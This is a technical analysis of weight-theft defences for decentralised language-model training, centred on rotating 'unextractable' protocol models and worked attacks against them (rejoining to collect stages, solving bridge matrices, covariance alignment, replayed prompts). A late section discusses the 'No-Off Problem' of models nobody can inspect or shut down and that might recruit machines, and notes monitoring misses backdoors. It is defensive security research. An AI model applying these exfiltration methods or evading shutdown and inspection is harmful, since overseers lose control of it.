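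A waiting queue slows a thief only if the weights arrive after the wait, and in Agora they arrive during it. Avraham and colleagues describe newcomers downloading their stage while they queue, which saves time for honest volunteers, and the start-up log in *Running Agora* shows the download finishing before the node is authorised. A thief might therefore be able to copy the weights and leave without ever joining, in which case the estimate of nine days is too high. Withholding the weights until admission would prevent this but make honest volunteers wait longer. Admitting the longest-waiting nodes first, as Long and colleagues propose, would also help, because anyone who keeps leaving would return to the back of the queue each time.

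Long and colleagues require applicants to prove they have the hardware, which limits how many identities an attacker can use at once. This does little to stop an attacker who uses identities one after another, because the same GPU can pass the test every time.

A charge for each new identity would work better. The attacker in the example needs about 120 identities, one for each place held, so a charge of about $290 each would raise the cost of the theft from $2,800 to a tenth of the cost of the run. Long suggests that contributors put down a deposit and lose it if a check finds their work incorrect. Organisers could likewise require a deposit for admission and return it after a few weeks' service, so that regular contributors lose nothing, though volunteers without $290 to spare would still be shut out.

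The strictest option is an allow-list, which admits only people or institutions the organisers have approved. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a report on an open run, mentions two earlier decentralised runs that used one. With an allow-list, a thief would need dozens of credible organisations instead of dozens of email addresses. Approved members could still pool their copies, and the organisers would give up the open participation that lets a run gather so much hardware.

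These measures all make a full set harder to collect, but none affects the copies a thief already has. Long and colleagues' own defence does affect them, because it regularly changes the weights so that copies taken at different times no longer work together.

### What an incomplete set is worth

An attacker can stop before collecting every stage, keep the stolen stages fixed, and train replacements for the rest. After 20 reassignments, the attacker in the example has only a 1% chance of holding all 32 stages, but holds about 28 on average. After 30, the chance of holding at least 31 is slightly better than even. Long and colleagues express the compute needed to train the replacements as a fraction α of the original training compute. In this case α is the excludability ratio, but they give no measured value for it.

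Research on recovering from crashes gives some idea of where a thief might start. *All is Not Lost* (2025) describes a way to rebuild a stage when every copy of it has vanished. If stage 17 is missing, its replacement begins as a weighted average of its neighbours:

W₁₇ = (ω₁₆W₁₆ + ω₁₈W₁₈) / (ω₁₆ + ω₁₈)

Here W is a stage's weights and ω is the squared size of its latest weight gradient, so the neighbour that is still changing more has more influence on the new stage. The method then raises the new stage's learning rate by 10%, and training continues from the current batch.

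A thief could copy this method, but under less favourable conditions. After a crash, the rest of the run can still adapt to the new stage and supply the computation, whereas a thief would have to supply all the computation for the training alone.

Freezing the stolen stages roughly halves the computation per token. In ordinary training, the forward pass, the activation gradients and the weight gradients each take about a third of the computation. By training only stage 17, the thief skips nearly all the weight gradients and needs activation gradients only for the second half of the model. If the new stage needed 5% of the original text, α would be about 0.025. The 5% is an assumption, but α would reach 0.1 only if the thief had to train on about a fifth of the text.

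The end stages are harder to replace because each has only one neighbour. *All is Not Lost* reports that simply copying that neighbour causes a significant drop in performance, though the paper also offers an extended method for these stages. An operator who keeps both ends, as Pluralis did, therefore withholds the parts that a thief would find hardest to rebuild. In Pluralis-8B, these included 12 of the 32 transformer blocks.

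Keeping the last stage private may not protect all of it once customers can pay to query the model. Long and colleagues cite earlier research that used a limited number of paid queries to recover a language model's projection layer, which turns its final activations into predictions.

An attacker might also rebuild a missing middle stage from the traffic around it. Someone with nodes at stages 16 and 18 sees stage 17's inputs and outputs whenever a batch passes through both nodes. With ten replicas of each stage and random routing, that happens for about one batch in 100. The attacker could train a substitute for stage 17 on those input-output pairs without running the rest of the model, which would take much less compute than training it in place. Operators can estimate α for their own model by deleting a stage from a saved checkpoint, freezing the others, and measuring how much training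 each method needs to recover the original loss.

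## Making parts copied at different times incompatible

A thief who keeps rejoining collects stages copied hours or days apart, which may still work together. Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs) to prevent this. At regular intervals, neighbouring stages agree on a secret way to scramble the activations that pass between them, adjust their weights to match, and delete the secret. The model's output stays the same, but a stage copied before several of these changes no longer works with a neighbour copied after them.

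### One change at one boundary

Take the boundary between stages 17 and 18. Let V be the last weight matrix in stage 17, U the first in stage 18, and x the row of numbers that reaches V. Stage 17 sends xV across the boundary, and stage 18 multiplies it by U to get xVU. A single change, or transform step, goes like this:

1. Insert an identity matrix I, which has no effect, between the two: VU = VIU.
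2. Draw a random invertible matrix T, called the transform, and write I as TT⁻¹.
3. Replace V with VT in stage 17 and U with T⁻¹U in stage 18. Their product is still VU.
4. Delete T and T⁻¹ on both sides.

Stage 17 draws the matrices and sends them to stage 18. At the next step, stage 17 draws a new T, and both stages fold it into their weights, which already include every earlier T.

An example with two-number activations can be worked by hand. Let x = (1, 2), and write [1 1; 0 1] for the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first transform is T₁ = [0 1; −1 0] and the second is T₂ = [0 1; 1 0].

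| Copies used | V | Sent across | U | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from before any transform | [1 1; 0 1] | (1, 3) | [2 0; 1 1] | (5, 3) |
| Both from step 1 | [−1 1; −1 0] | (−3, 1) | [−1 −1; 2 0] | (5, 3) |
| Both from step 2 | [1 −1; 0 −1] | (1, −3) | [2 0; −1 −1] | (5, 3) |
| Stage 17 from before, stage 18 from step 2 | [1 1; 0 1] | (1, 3) | [2 0; −1 −1] | (−1, −3) |

The mixed pair gives the wrong answer because the old copy of stage 17 sends (1, 3) where the newer stage 18 needs (1, −3). Multiplying (1, 3) by T₁T₂ = [1 0; 0 −1] would correct it. The product of all the transforms between two copies is called the bridge matrix. Guessing a bridge matrix is infeasible at realistic model sizes. Activations in Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models tested, are 2,048 numbers wide, so each bridge matrix has about 4.2 million entries.

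However, if the two copies are only one step apart, the bridge matrix is a single transform, and the node that took the later copy has just used it. Long and colleagues therefore make every newcomer wait two transform steps before taking part. With a transform every 30 seconds, the wait is one minute, and they expect the authentication checks to take that long anyway. The delay stops a machine from leaving stage 17 and reaching stage 18 in time, but it doesn't stop an attacker who already has a node in each stage.

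### Fitting the transforms into a transformer

Real stages do more than multiply by a chain of matrices. Most current language models also rescale each activation before multiplying it by the next matrix. They usually do this with a function called RMSNorm, which divides the row by its root-mean-square, a measure of its size. If T stretches the row, stage 18 divides by the wrong size before T⁻¹ can undo the stretching.

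The workaround uses an extra matrix Q that starts as a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a row without changing its length. Stage 18 measures the size of xQ instead of x, and at every step it replaces Q with T⁻¹Q. When the scrambled row xT arrives, the stage computes xT · T⁻¹Q = xQ, which has the same length as the original x. RMSNorm's learned scaling weights, one per column, move into the next matrix.

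The stage needs Q only if the transforms can stretch the row. Orthogonal transforms never change its length. In the example, the activations (1, 3), (−3, 1) and (1, −3) all have the same length.

Skip connections need another extra matrix, and this one turns out to be useful. A transformer layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so part of the input bypasses the layer's weights. Without a correction, that part would leave the stage still scrambled for the boundary it came in by. Long and colleagues put a matrix K on the bypass. It starts as the identity, and at each step the stage updates it to

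K ← T_in⁻¹ K T_out

where T_in is the new transform at the boundary with the previous stage and T_out the one at the boundary with the next. (A full layer has two bypasses, one around its attention part and one around its feed-forward part, with a further transform between them.)

K depends on both boundaries at once. In a stage without skip connections, some weights depend only on the boundary with stage 16 and the rest only on the boundary with stage 18. Long and colleagues call this partial incompatibility. A thief could visit such a stage twice and join the front weights from the visit that matches stage 16 to the back weights from the visit that matches stage 18. K can't be divided this way, so they conclude that everything in the stage must come from the same moment. They call this full incompatibility, and transformers have it automatically.

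### The chance of a matching set

Under full incompatibility, Long and colleagues reason that a thief can convert copies from one step earlier or later to the step in between, and so needs all the stages from within three consecutive steps. Suppose again that the organisers refill every place at random at each step, and that the attacker gets any particular place with probability p. Over three steps each stage offers 3R places, so the chance of having held it at least once is

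q = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R)

and the chance of having held all S stages is q^S. In T steps there are T − 2 windows of three. Treating them as independent gives

chance of a matching set = 1 − (1 − q^S)^(T−2)

For the attacker with ten of the 1,000 nodes, q is about 0.26, so the estimated chance of success in one window, q³², is about 2 in 10¹⁹. The true chance is zero, because ten nodes can fill at most 30 places in three steps and the model has 32 stages. Without the transforms, this attacker had an even chance of collecting a full set after 38 reassignments.

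Partial incompatibility would give almost no protection here. The thief would need to copy both stages of each neighbouring pair in the same window, but could collect the 31 pairs in different windows. The probability of getting a given pair in any one window is q², or about 7%, so the ten-node attacker would have the whole model within 100 steps about 97% of the time.

Even with full incompatibility, the protection weakens quickly as the attacker grows.

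| Attacker's nodes, out of 1,000 | Chance in one three-step window | Upper limit per starting step, counting longer chains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 in 10¹⁹ | 1.5 in 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | 1 in 90 billion | 1 in 650 million |
| 30 | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 6,200 |
| 50 | 1 in 2,300 | No useful limit |
| 100 | 25% | No useful limit |

The last column is included because the three-step condition is stricter than necessary. A thief can insert a bridge matrix at one boundary without affecting any other, so stage 1 from step 100, stage 2 from step 101, stage 3 from step 102 and so on would also fit together, with one known transform at each join. The copies can span 32 steps as long as those of neighbouring stages are never more than one step apart.

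There are 3³¹ such chains from any starting step, and each works with probability a³², where a = 1 − (1 − p)^R is the chance of holding a given stage at a given step. The product of these two numbers is the limit in the table. For ten nodes it is still negligible. For 50 nodes it is about 126, which is above 1 and so puts no limit on the chance of success. That chance could be far higher than 1 in 2,300.

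The attacker's chances also improve over time. A service that applies a transform every 30 seconds goes through about a million steps a year. By Long and colleagues' formula, an attacker with 3% of the pool would have about an 8% chance of getting a matching set within a year.

The key quantity in these formulas is pR, the average number of replicas of each stage that the attacker holds. In a pool of 10,000 nodes with 100 replicas per stage, an attacker with 1% of the nodes would have a 20% chance in every window. But the detector of false activations would benefit from having 100 replicas, since it relies on an honest majority in every stage. Organisers therefore need to consider both defences when choosing the number of replicas.

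Real runs don't reshuffle at every step, and Long and colleagues would have each machine keep its stage. If no machine moves, even 100 attacking nodes have only about a one-in-a-million chance of covering all 32 stages. But a dishonest node can save the transforms it should delete, which gives it the bridge matrices at its own boundaries for as long as it keeps its stage. After training, a thief could even work out these matrices by comparing two copies of the same stage, since only the transforms would differ. The odds for a finished model may therefore be closer to those for partial incompatibility.

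### Keeping rounding errors small

An invertible matrix and its inverse cancel exactly in theory, but computers round every multiplication, and the errors build up as the stages fold in successive transforms. How fast they grow depends on the transform's condition number, the ratio of the most it stretches any row to the least. Long and colleagues show that the bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of transforms when the condition number is 1, as it is for an orthogonal matrix, and exponentially when it is higher.

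They also tried transforms that stretch different directions by random factors between e^(−ε) and e^ε, hoping to make stolen weights harder to repair by further training. Each matrix can have a condition number as high as e^(2ε). At ε = 0.1 that is only 1.22, but after 100 transforms the condition number can reach e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

Orthogonal matrices have other advantages. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the stages don't need to compute or store it separately. The matrices can also be drawn uniformly from all orthogonal matrices of a given size, so a thief has no likelier candidates to try first. When Long and colleagues applied such transforms to random weights, the transformed weights had almost no similarity to the originals.

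To measure the damage from rounding, they applied 10,000 orthogonal transforms to two published models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and tested the models on text from Wikipedia. In 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the original and transformed models' predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, stayed below 0.00004.

Both 16-bit formats did much worse, and the models eventually became unusable. The remedy is to keep a high-precision copy of each stage on disk, apply the transforms to that copy, and load a rounded version onto the GPU after each step. This made the drift negligible in every format.

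At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover about three and a half days. A year of service would need a hundred times as many. For high-precision storage, Long and colleagues estimate an error of roughly one part in a million after 10,000 transforms, so the same bound gives about one part in 10,000 after a year. That error would probably be tolerable, but they tested far fewer transforms than a year would require. Small errors matter less during training, because later weight updates correct them.

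### Which optimisers still work

Transforming the weights during training creates a problem for the optimiser, the rule that turns weight gradients into weight changes. It uses earlier gradients, which were computed for the weights as they were before the latest transform. When V becomes VT, its gradient G becomes G(T⁻¹)ᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. If T is orthogonal, (T⁻¹)ᵀ equals T, so the gradient rotates exactly as the weights do. A stage can rotate its momentum, a running average of past gradients, in the same way.

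Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, called the second moment, so that it can take smaller steps where gradients have been large. Squaring discards the signs, which the stage would need to compute the correct average after a rotation. Suppose two weights had gradients of (3, 1) in one run and (3, −1) in another. Both runs store the squares (9, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, the correct squares are (2, 8) in one run and (8, 2) in the other, so the stage can't compute them from (9, 1) alone.

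Muon, a newer optimiser, stores only momentum. It keeps the directions in which the momentum matrix stretches its input and sets each stretch factor to 1. Rotating the matrix before this operation gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. A Muon run with orthogonal transforms should therefore follow the same path as one without them, apart from rounding.

Long and colleagues checked this by training three sizes of an existing, modernised version of GPT-2, an older language model, on 1.9 billion tokens of web text. They applied a transform every half a million tokens, about 3,800 times in all. The table gives the final validation losses, where lower is better.

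| Transforms | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Orthogonal | 3.27 | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| Stretching, ε = 0.01 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Stretching, ε = 0.1 | 3.66 | 3.74 | 4.48 |
| Stretching, ε = 0.5 | 5.09 | 5.01 | 5.13 |

The orthogonal transforms did no measurable harm, and neither did slight stretching. But stretching at ε = 0.1 harmed the largest model more than the others, which suggests that stretching may be less suitable for large models.

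An optimiser could compensate for stretching if each stage stored the product of all its past transforms. Long and colleagues reject this because a thief who copied that product could use it to undo the transforms.

The transforms need a suitable optimiser. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so its operators could not have added them without changing how they trained the model. If they had restarted the second moment after each transform, with a transform every 100 steps, AdamW would have spent much of the run working from poor estimates, since Avraham and colleagues gave newcomers 100 steps to rebuild theirs.

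Switching to Muon looks more promising. Pluralis describes NuMuon, a version of Muon that produces more compressible weights, and reports that it works at billion-parameter scale. NuMuon limits the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of its updates. Rotation doesn't change that sum, so NuMuon should in principle be compatible with orthogonal transforms.

### Costs on one machine and across the internet

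Long and colleagues measured the overhead of applying a transform every 30 seconds while serving Llama 3.2 1B on an A100 GPU. Latency rose by about 3%, bandwidth by 0.1%, and GPU memory by 10%, or about 1 GB. Generating the random matrices took nearly all the time in a transform step. During training, where the other work is much heavier, a transform every 100 steps increased time by 1.6% and memory by less than 1%.

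The 3% covers the transform steps themselves. The memory increase comes from four extra matrices in each layer, which make the layer about a fifth larger. The GPU also has to multiply every token by these matrices. With orthogonal transforms, the two matrices that correct RMSNorm are unnecessary, so an efficient implementation could drop half of this extra work.

All these measurements come from simulations on a single machine, but in a real run the matrices have to cross home internet connections. Pluralis-8B's activations are 5,120 numbers wide, so one transform in 32-bit precision would be 839 megabits and take about four seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. All ten replicas on each side of a boundary need the same transform, since any of them may handle the next batch. If the node that drew the matrix had to send it to the other 19 itself, it would need about 80 seconds, which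 is too slow for a new transform every 30 seconds. Several nodes could share the sending, however.

The 0.1% bandwidth figure also assumes uncompressed activations. Agora's hundredfold compression depends on a small space that both sides share. A random transform would move that space, so the nodes would have to update their compression at every step as well. No published experiment combines compression with random transforms. Even if they can work together, one full transform would use as much bandwidth as about 125 compressed activations.

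Sharing each transform among 20 nodes also makes it less secret. In the running example, the chance that at least one of those nodes belongs to the attacker is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Timing the transforms may be the hardest part. In Pluralis-8B, trainers saved each activation during the forward pass and sent it back to the same node for the backward pass. If the node's weights were transformed between the two passes, the saved activation would no longer match them. The organisers would have to let every batch in progress finish before each transform, or make nodes keep the old weights until the last batch that used them had returned.

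The transforms would also make missed messages more harmful. Avraham and colleagues report that in many averaging rounds at least one node completely failed to average its weights with the others. Those nodes kept slightly different values, and training continued with little harm. But a node that missed a transform would send its neighbours scrambled activations until somebody repaired it.

Transforms would also make it harder for newcomers to join. Contributors to Pluralis-8B started from checkpoints that the operator saved every 500 steps. With transforms, an old checkpoint would be useless unless the newcomer also received every transform applied since it was saved, and together those transforms form the bridge matrix that the design is meant to hide. The newcomer would have to copy the current weights from a live replica instead, which would add to the load on honest nodes.

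Long and colleagues presented the design at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, but there is no sign that a public run has used it. Avraham and colleagues describe it as an extension of their system, and Pluralis does not list it among the research behind Agora. Anyone assessing an Agora run should therefore assume that parts copied at different times are compatible, unless the organisers can show otherwise.

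### Models that outsiders cannot inspect or switch off

If the transforms work as intended, they also keep the weights from people with good reasons to examine them. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out safety tests that look inside the model, such as checks for unwanted associations in its activations. They warn that the design could help people run harmful or unregulated AI services without fear of a takedown or a forensic investigation.

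As remedies, they suggest that a varied group of participants jointly monitor the model and enforce rules for its use, and that the system continuously publish measurements for outsiders to check. Both would help against a model that misbehaves often, but much less against a backdoor, which ordinary monitoring is unlikely to trigger.

Long considers the core risk of this kind of training to be the No-Off Problem, the difficulty of shutting the model down. A datacentre's owner can cut the power, but Long argues that a run without an owner would stop only if all the participants withdrew within a short time, giving up their income, and newcomers turned down the same income. A sufficiently persuasive model might also recruit more machines for itself.

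Outsiders might still derail a training run with bad gradients, but Long points out that this would be ineffective if checks on participants' work were nearly perfect and took little compute. Stopping the run might then require physically disrupting the communication network. Better defences against saboteurs would therefore also remove a way to stop a run in an emergency. Bad gradients also can't affect a model that has already finished training.

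Long nevertheless argues that collective training lowers the overall risk. The data and methods would be public, no single company would control the model, and nobody could extract the weights and remove the safeguards. The argument about safeguards is good, provided the weights really can't be extracted. Openness about the training is a weaker substitute for inspecting the model, because knowing what went into a model doesn't reveal everything it has learned, and a dishonest participant could have altered a stage during training.

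Long may overstate how many people would have to cooperate to stop a run, since a pipeline can't work without all its stages. In the running example, the operators of the ten nodes that hold stage 17 could halt the model by leaving together and deleting their copies, at least until somebody restored or rebuilt the stage. This would be hard to organise if, as Long and colleagues intend, operators don't know which stage their nodes hold.

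Pluralis-8B never had a No-Off Problem, because the company ran the first and last stages and could have stopped the model by shutting them down. Inspectors could also have examined its saved checkpoints. Avraham and colleagues would like future versions to work without any central coordination. Organisers who do this lose their own ability to shut the model down, and if they also stop saving checkpoints of every stage, they can no longer inspect it themselves.

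## Testing whether the transforms can be undone

A thief with mismatched copies of every stage lacks only the bridge matrices that connect them. Long and colleagues consider two ways to overcome this, calculating the matrices from activations and retraining the stolen model, and conclude that neither is practical. Their argument against calculating the matrices depends on who can choose the model's inputs, and they tested only the version of retraining that is hardest for the thief.

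### Calculating a bridge matrix from activations

Suppose a thief's node held stage 17 at one time and stage 18 at a later time. The thief recorded the outputs of stage 17 as a grid X and, later, the inputs of stage 18 as a grid X′, with one row per token. If the same text produced both grids, and only the transforms changed in between, then

X′ = XB

where B is the missing bridge matrix.

With two-number activations, two tokens are enough to find B. In the earlier example, stage 17 sent (1, 3) before any transform, and the same token arrived as (1, −3) after the second transform. If another token stayed at (2, 0), the only matrix that fits both is [1 0; 0 −1], which is B. For activations 2,048 numbers wide, finding B takes 2,048 independent rows, which a single batch can supply.

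Rounding makes the fit slightly inexact, so the thief would look for the transform that fits best. For orthogonal transforms, this is a standard calculation called orthogonal Procrustes. The thief computes XᵀX′, factors it by singular value decomposition into LΣRᵀ, and takes B = LRᵀ.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that this attack would bring the excludability ratio close to zero. They consider it impractical because the organisers send text to pipelines at random, so the same text is very unlikely to reach the thief at both times. A thief with a node in stage 17 or earlier at both times could force a match by sending the same made-up activations from it each time. As a defence, Long and colleagues propose comparing each node's activations with earlier activations from the same stage and with those from other replicas. They expect this to expose the thief before the second attempt, but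 don't test it.

The check would have to work very quickly, since one false batch on each occasion is enough. The activations also needn't look false, because a thief could record a genuine batch the first time and replay it later, after converting it with the transforms the node had received in between. The replayed numbers would be distributed like genuine activations, so only a check that recomputed the node's work would be likely to expose them.

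Once the model is in use, the thief can repeat an input more easily by becoming a customer. The thief submits the same 4,096-token prompt whenever their node holds a new stage. With ten replicas and random routing, the prompt reaches the thief's node once in every ten submissions on average. The thief can recognise it because orthogonal transforms don't change the dot products between tokens. Covering 32 stages takes about 1.3 million tokens of queries. Every activation is genuine, so a check on distributions would not detect the attack.

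A thief with a copy of stage 1 wouldn't need to use the same prompt each time. After recording what stage 2 received for a known text, the thief could run that text through the stolen stage 1 and solve for the first bridge matrix. The thief could then join stages 1 and 2 and do the same at the next boundary, continuing to the last one. Keeping stage 1 private blocks this attack but not the one that repeats a prompt. Both attacks follow from the algebra and are untested, but Long and colleagues' argument about random text doesn't rule them out.

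A thief who visits the same stage twice may also learn more than the design intends. Long and colleagues describe Q, the extra matrix that corrects RMSNorm, as fixed, so it changes only with the transforms and not with training. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the copies from the two visits, the bridge matrix at the stage's entrance is Q₁Q₂⁻¹. The thief can then use the matrices on the skip connections to calculate the bridge matrix at the exit, provided that training doesn't change them either. The thief could therefore convert a whole stage from one time to another even in the middle of training, and the odds of a matching set would move towards the much higher odds for partial incompatibility. Organisers who use orthogonal transforms can leave Q out, which would prevent this exact calculation, but the thief could still use the ordinary weights to approximate the bridge matrices if those weights had changed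 little between visits.

### Retraining the mismatched stages

A thief who can't calculate the bridge matrices can instead train the whole model, starting from the stolen weights, until it works again. To measure how much training this takes, Long and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, treated every layer as a separate stage, and transformed the weights so that no two neighbouring layers matched. They did this with both Meta's published weights and a set they had trained themselves on FineWeb, a large collection of web text.

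The stitched models started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Long and colleagues then trained them on FineWeb and compared how much training they needed with how much a model trained from scratch needed to reach the same perplexity.

| Target perplexity | Cost with orthogonal transforms | Cost with stretching transforms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | At least 60% of training from scratch | Similar, or slightly more with strong stretching |
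| 17 | At least 80% | About 100% |

Meta's original model scores about 19 on the same text, so the first target is close to what the thief set out to steal. Training a model from scratch to a score of 17 took 20 billion tokens, roughly the amount that makes the best use of compute for a model this size. The stolen weights therefore saved the thief at most about 4 billion tokens of training.

Long originally required that extracting a usable model cost more than training one from scratch. Retraining at 60% to 80% of that cost doesn't meet this standard, but it is far above the ratio of 0.1 that Long and colleagues now consider sufficient. In the running example, the excludability ratio would rise from about 0.007 to at least 0.6 if retraining were the thief's best option.

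Long and colleagues conclude that the ratio doesn't fall below 0.6 even when the thief has every stage. The experiment shows this for one method on one small model, but the ratio depends on the available method that uses the least compute. There are two obvious ways to reduce the compute needed for retraining.

Retraining a stitched model might take less compute if it had fewer mismatched boundaries. The test put a mismatch at all 15 boundaries between Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers. Pluralis-8B had 32 transformer blocks in seven stages, so a thief with one copy of each stage would face only six mismatches, with several consecutive blocks intact between them. Long and colleagues tried stitched models with only a few mismatches and found that the best learning rate was closer to the one for fine-tuning a working model, 0.00002, than to the one for training from scratch, 0.0003. The lower rate suggests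 that more of the original model was worth preserving, so retraining may have taken much less compute, but they don't report how much these runs used.

An attacker can also reduce the number of mismatches by waiting. Suppose the organisers reshuffle all the places at every transform step, as the earlier estimates assumed. The attacker with ten of the 1,000 nodes then has a 0.46% chance of getting four given neighbouring stages in any three-step window. After 3,000 steps, or about a day at one every 30 seconds, the chance of having the whole model as eight groups of four matching stages is better than 90%, and only seven of the 31 boundaries would be mismatched. The same attacker can't get all 32 stages in one window.

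The other way is to train only the bridge matrices. The stolen stages are correct apart from their coordinates, so one matrix at each boundary would repair the model completely. Fifteen matrices of 4.2 million entries each come to 63 million numbers, about 5% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B. Long and colleagues don't mention trying this.

Training only the bridge matrices might not be easy, because when every boundary is wrong, the model's output is close to noise and the gradients may be little help in correcting any one matrix. Freezing the other weights also saves only about a third of the computation per token, so the thief would benefit mainly if the matrices needed far less training text than the full model. That seems more likely with six or seven boundaries than with 15. Anyone relying on the 60% figure should repeat the test with the stage boundaries of the actual run, training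 the bridge matrices both alone and together with the other weights.

### Lining up two different samples

The thief may be able to undo an orthogonal transform without repeating an input or knowing what text the node processed. Each token's activation can be treated as a point in space, and thousands of these points form a cloud that is longer in some directions than in others. Different text from the same source forms a cloud of nearly the same shape, and an orthogonal transform turns the cloud without changing its shape. A thief who has seen clouds from before and after the transform can work out the turn by lining up their axes.

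The covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape. Its eigenvectors are the directions of the axes, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. Let C be the covariance of the outputs of stage 17 at the first time and C′ the covariance of the inputs of stage 18 at the second, measured on different text. If the weights are fixed and B is orthogonal, then

C′ = BᵀCB

and the two matrices have the same eigenvalues. Put the eigenvectors of C in the columns of a matrix P, in order of their eigenvalues, and those of C′ in the columns of P′. If no two eigenvalues are equal,

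B = PDP′ᵀ

where D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1. The covariances therefore determine B except for these signs, because an axis has no front or back.

For example, let C = [100 0; 0 25] and C′ = [52 36; 36 73]. Both have eigenvalues 100 and 25. The long axis points along (1, 0) in the first cloud and (0.6, 0.8) in the second, and the short axis points along (0, 1) in the first and (−0.8, 0.6) in the second. This leaves four candidates for B, and the average activation identifies the right one. Suppose the average was (5, 10) in the first sample and (−5, 10) in the second.

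| Signs in D | Candidate for B | Average it predicts for the second sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | [0.6 0.8; −0.8 0.6] | (−5, 10) |
| 1, −1 | [0.6 0.8; 0.8 −0.6] | (11, −2) |
| −1, 1 | [−0.6 −0.8; −0.8 0.6] | (−11, 2) |
| −1, −1 | [−0.6 −0.8; 0.8 −0.6] | (5, −10) |

Only the first candidate fits. A model with a width of 2,048 has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible combinations of signs, but the thief can determine each sign separately by comparing the averages along one axis. Where an average is close to zero, the thief could use any skew in the cloud along that axis instead.

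Long and colleagues draw their orthogonal transforms uniformly, so a thief can't tell from a transformed weight matrix which transform produced it. But a thief who visits every stage also sees the activations on both sides of each boundary, expressed in the coordinate systems used at two different times. The covariance attack uses only recordings of these activations, so the thief can do all the assigned work honestly and send nothing suspicious.

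Three practical problems could defeat this mathematical argument. The first is sampling noise, which is worst where two axes have nearly the same variance. Suppose the variances of two neighbouring axes differ by a fraction g, and the thief has n independent tokens from each time. By a standard approximation, the estimate mixes the two axes by an angle of about √(2/n)/g radians. The table shows how many tokens would keep this error to 0.1 radians, or about six degrees. At the pace of Pluralis-8B, a replica that handled a tenth of the text would process about 14,500 tokens a second.

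| Difference in variance between neighbouring axes | Tokens needed from each time | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 million | 2 minutes |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 4 hours |
| 0.01% | 20 billion | 16 days |

If the variances fell evenly by a factor of 1,000 across 2,048 axes, neighbouring variances would differ by about 0.34%, and 20 minutes of traffic would be enough to tell them apart. Real variances are not evenly spaced, so some pairs would be much closer and the thief couldn't separate them this way. Tokens from the same text are also related, so the thief would need more of them. Changing the transforms during the recording is less of an obstacle, because the node receives each new transform and the thief can use it to convert all the activations to the same coordinates.

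Near-equal variances are a separate problem for the thief. If the cloud has exactly equal variance in every direction within a plane, any rotation in that plane fits the covariance equally well, however much data the thief has. The estimate would then be right for some axes and scrambled for others, but it could still be a much better starting point for retraining than a random matrix.

The third problem is that training changes the weights, and therefore the shape of the cloud. Two samples taken days apart early in a run might not line up at all, but this wouldn't protect a finished model, because its weights no longer change.

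Stretching transforms would make the covariance attack harder because they change the shape of the cloud, and many different matrices B then satisfy C′ = BᵀCB. Slight stretching left training unharmed, and even its effect on the cloud would grow over many transforms. But stretching wouldn't stop a thief who can repeat a prompt, since X′ = XB has a single solution for any invertible B if the rows are varied enough.

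### Attacks on similar schemes

Several 2026 studies attacked other systems that hide weights or activations by reordering or rotating them. None attacked UPMs, but they provide evidence on three assumptions in Long and colleagues' defence: that inputs rarely repeat, that frequent changes help, and that a rotation is hard to identify.

Repeating an input is practical when the attacker is a customer. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a server keeps the weights secret but lets the customer's computer do part of the work. The server protects the weights by shuffling the numbers in each activation before sending it, using a new order for every query. Li and colleagues sent the same prompt tens of thousands of times. Rounding in the encryption made the results differ very slightly, so they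 could match each number to its nearest counterpart, put the activations in a common order, and solve for the weights.

The queries cost about $1. The table shows the perplexity of the two models they attacked.

| Version | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Stolen | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Stolen, after at most six minutes of fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Li and colleagues warn that the copies become less accurate as models grow, and both of these models are small. Shuffling also hides the numbers less well than rotation, because it moves each number without changing it. A rotation mixes all the numbers together, so matching individual numbers wouldn't work against UPMs. But a thief attacking UPMs doesn't need to match numbers, because the repeated prompt already shows which rows correspond.

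In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also used a chosen prompt, this time to recover other users' text. They attacked KV-Cloak, which rotates and shuffles the intermediate values that a language model stores for earlier tokens in order to protect them. Their prompt repeated a single token, which made all the rows of stored values identical, so shuffling had no effect on them. They worked out the secret rotations from the small differences that remained, then recovered every token in the stored blocks they attacked. The recovered tokens were in no particular order, but a language model then arranged them into readable text close in meaning to the original. Yi and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters.

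Yi and colleagues could find KV-Cloak's rotation from one known row because KV-Cloak rotates numbers only in pairs. They note that one row wouldn't determine a general orthogonal matrix, which UPMs use, but a UPM thief with a long prompt has thousands of known rows. Yi and colleagues' attack also depended on KV-Cloak reusing its secrets, and changing those secrets stopped one calibration from working on later requests. UPMs change theirs at every step, so each bridge matrix connects only two particular times, but the thief needs only one per boundary.

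Changing the transforms frequently can even help an attacker, because it exposes several transformed versions of the same weights. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked methods for hiding a model's weights from the owner of the device it runs on. These methods reorder and rescale the columns of each weight matrix, or add simple masks to it, and some change these transforms regularly. The researchers lined up the columns across at least four versions and removed the masks, then used the public model from which the secret one had been fine-tuned to restore the columns' original order.

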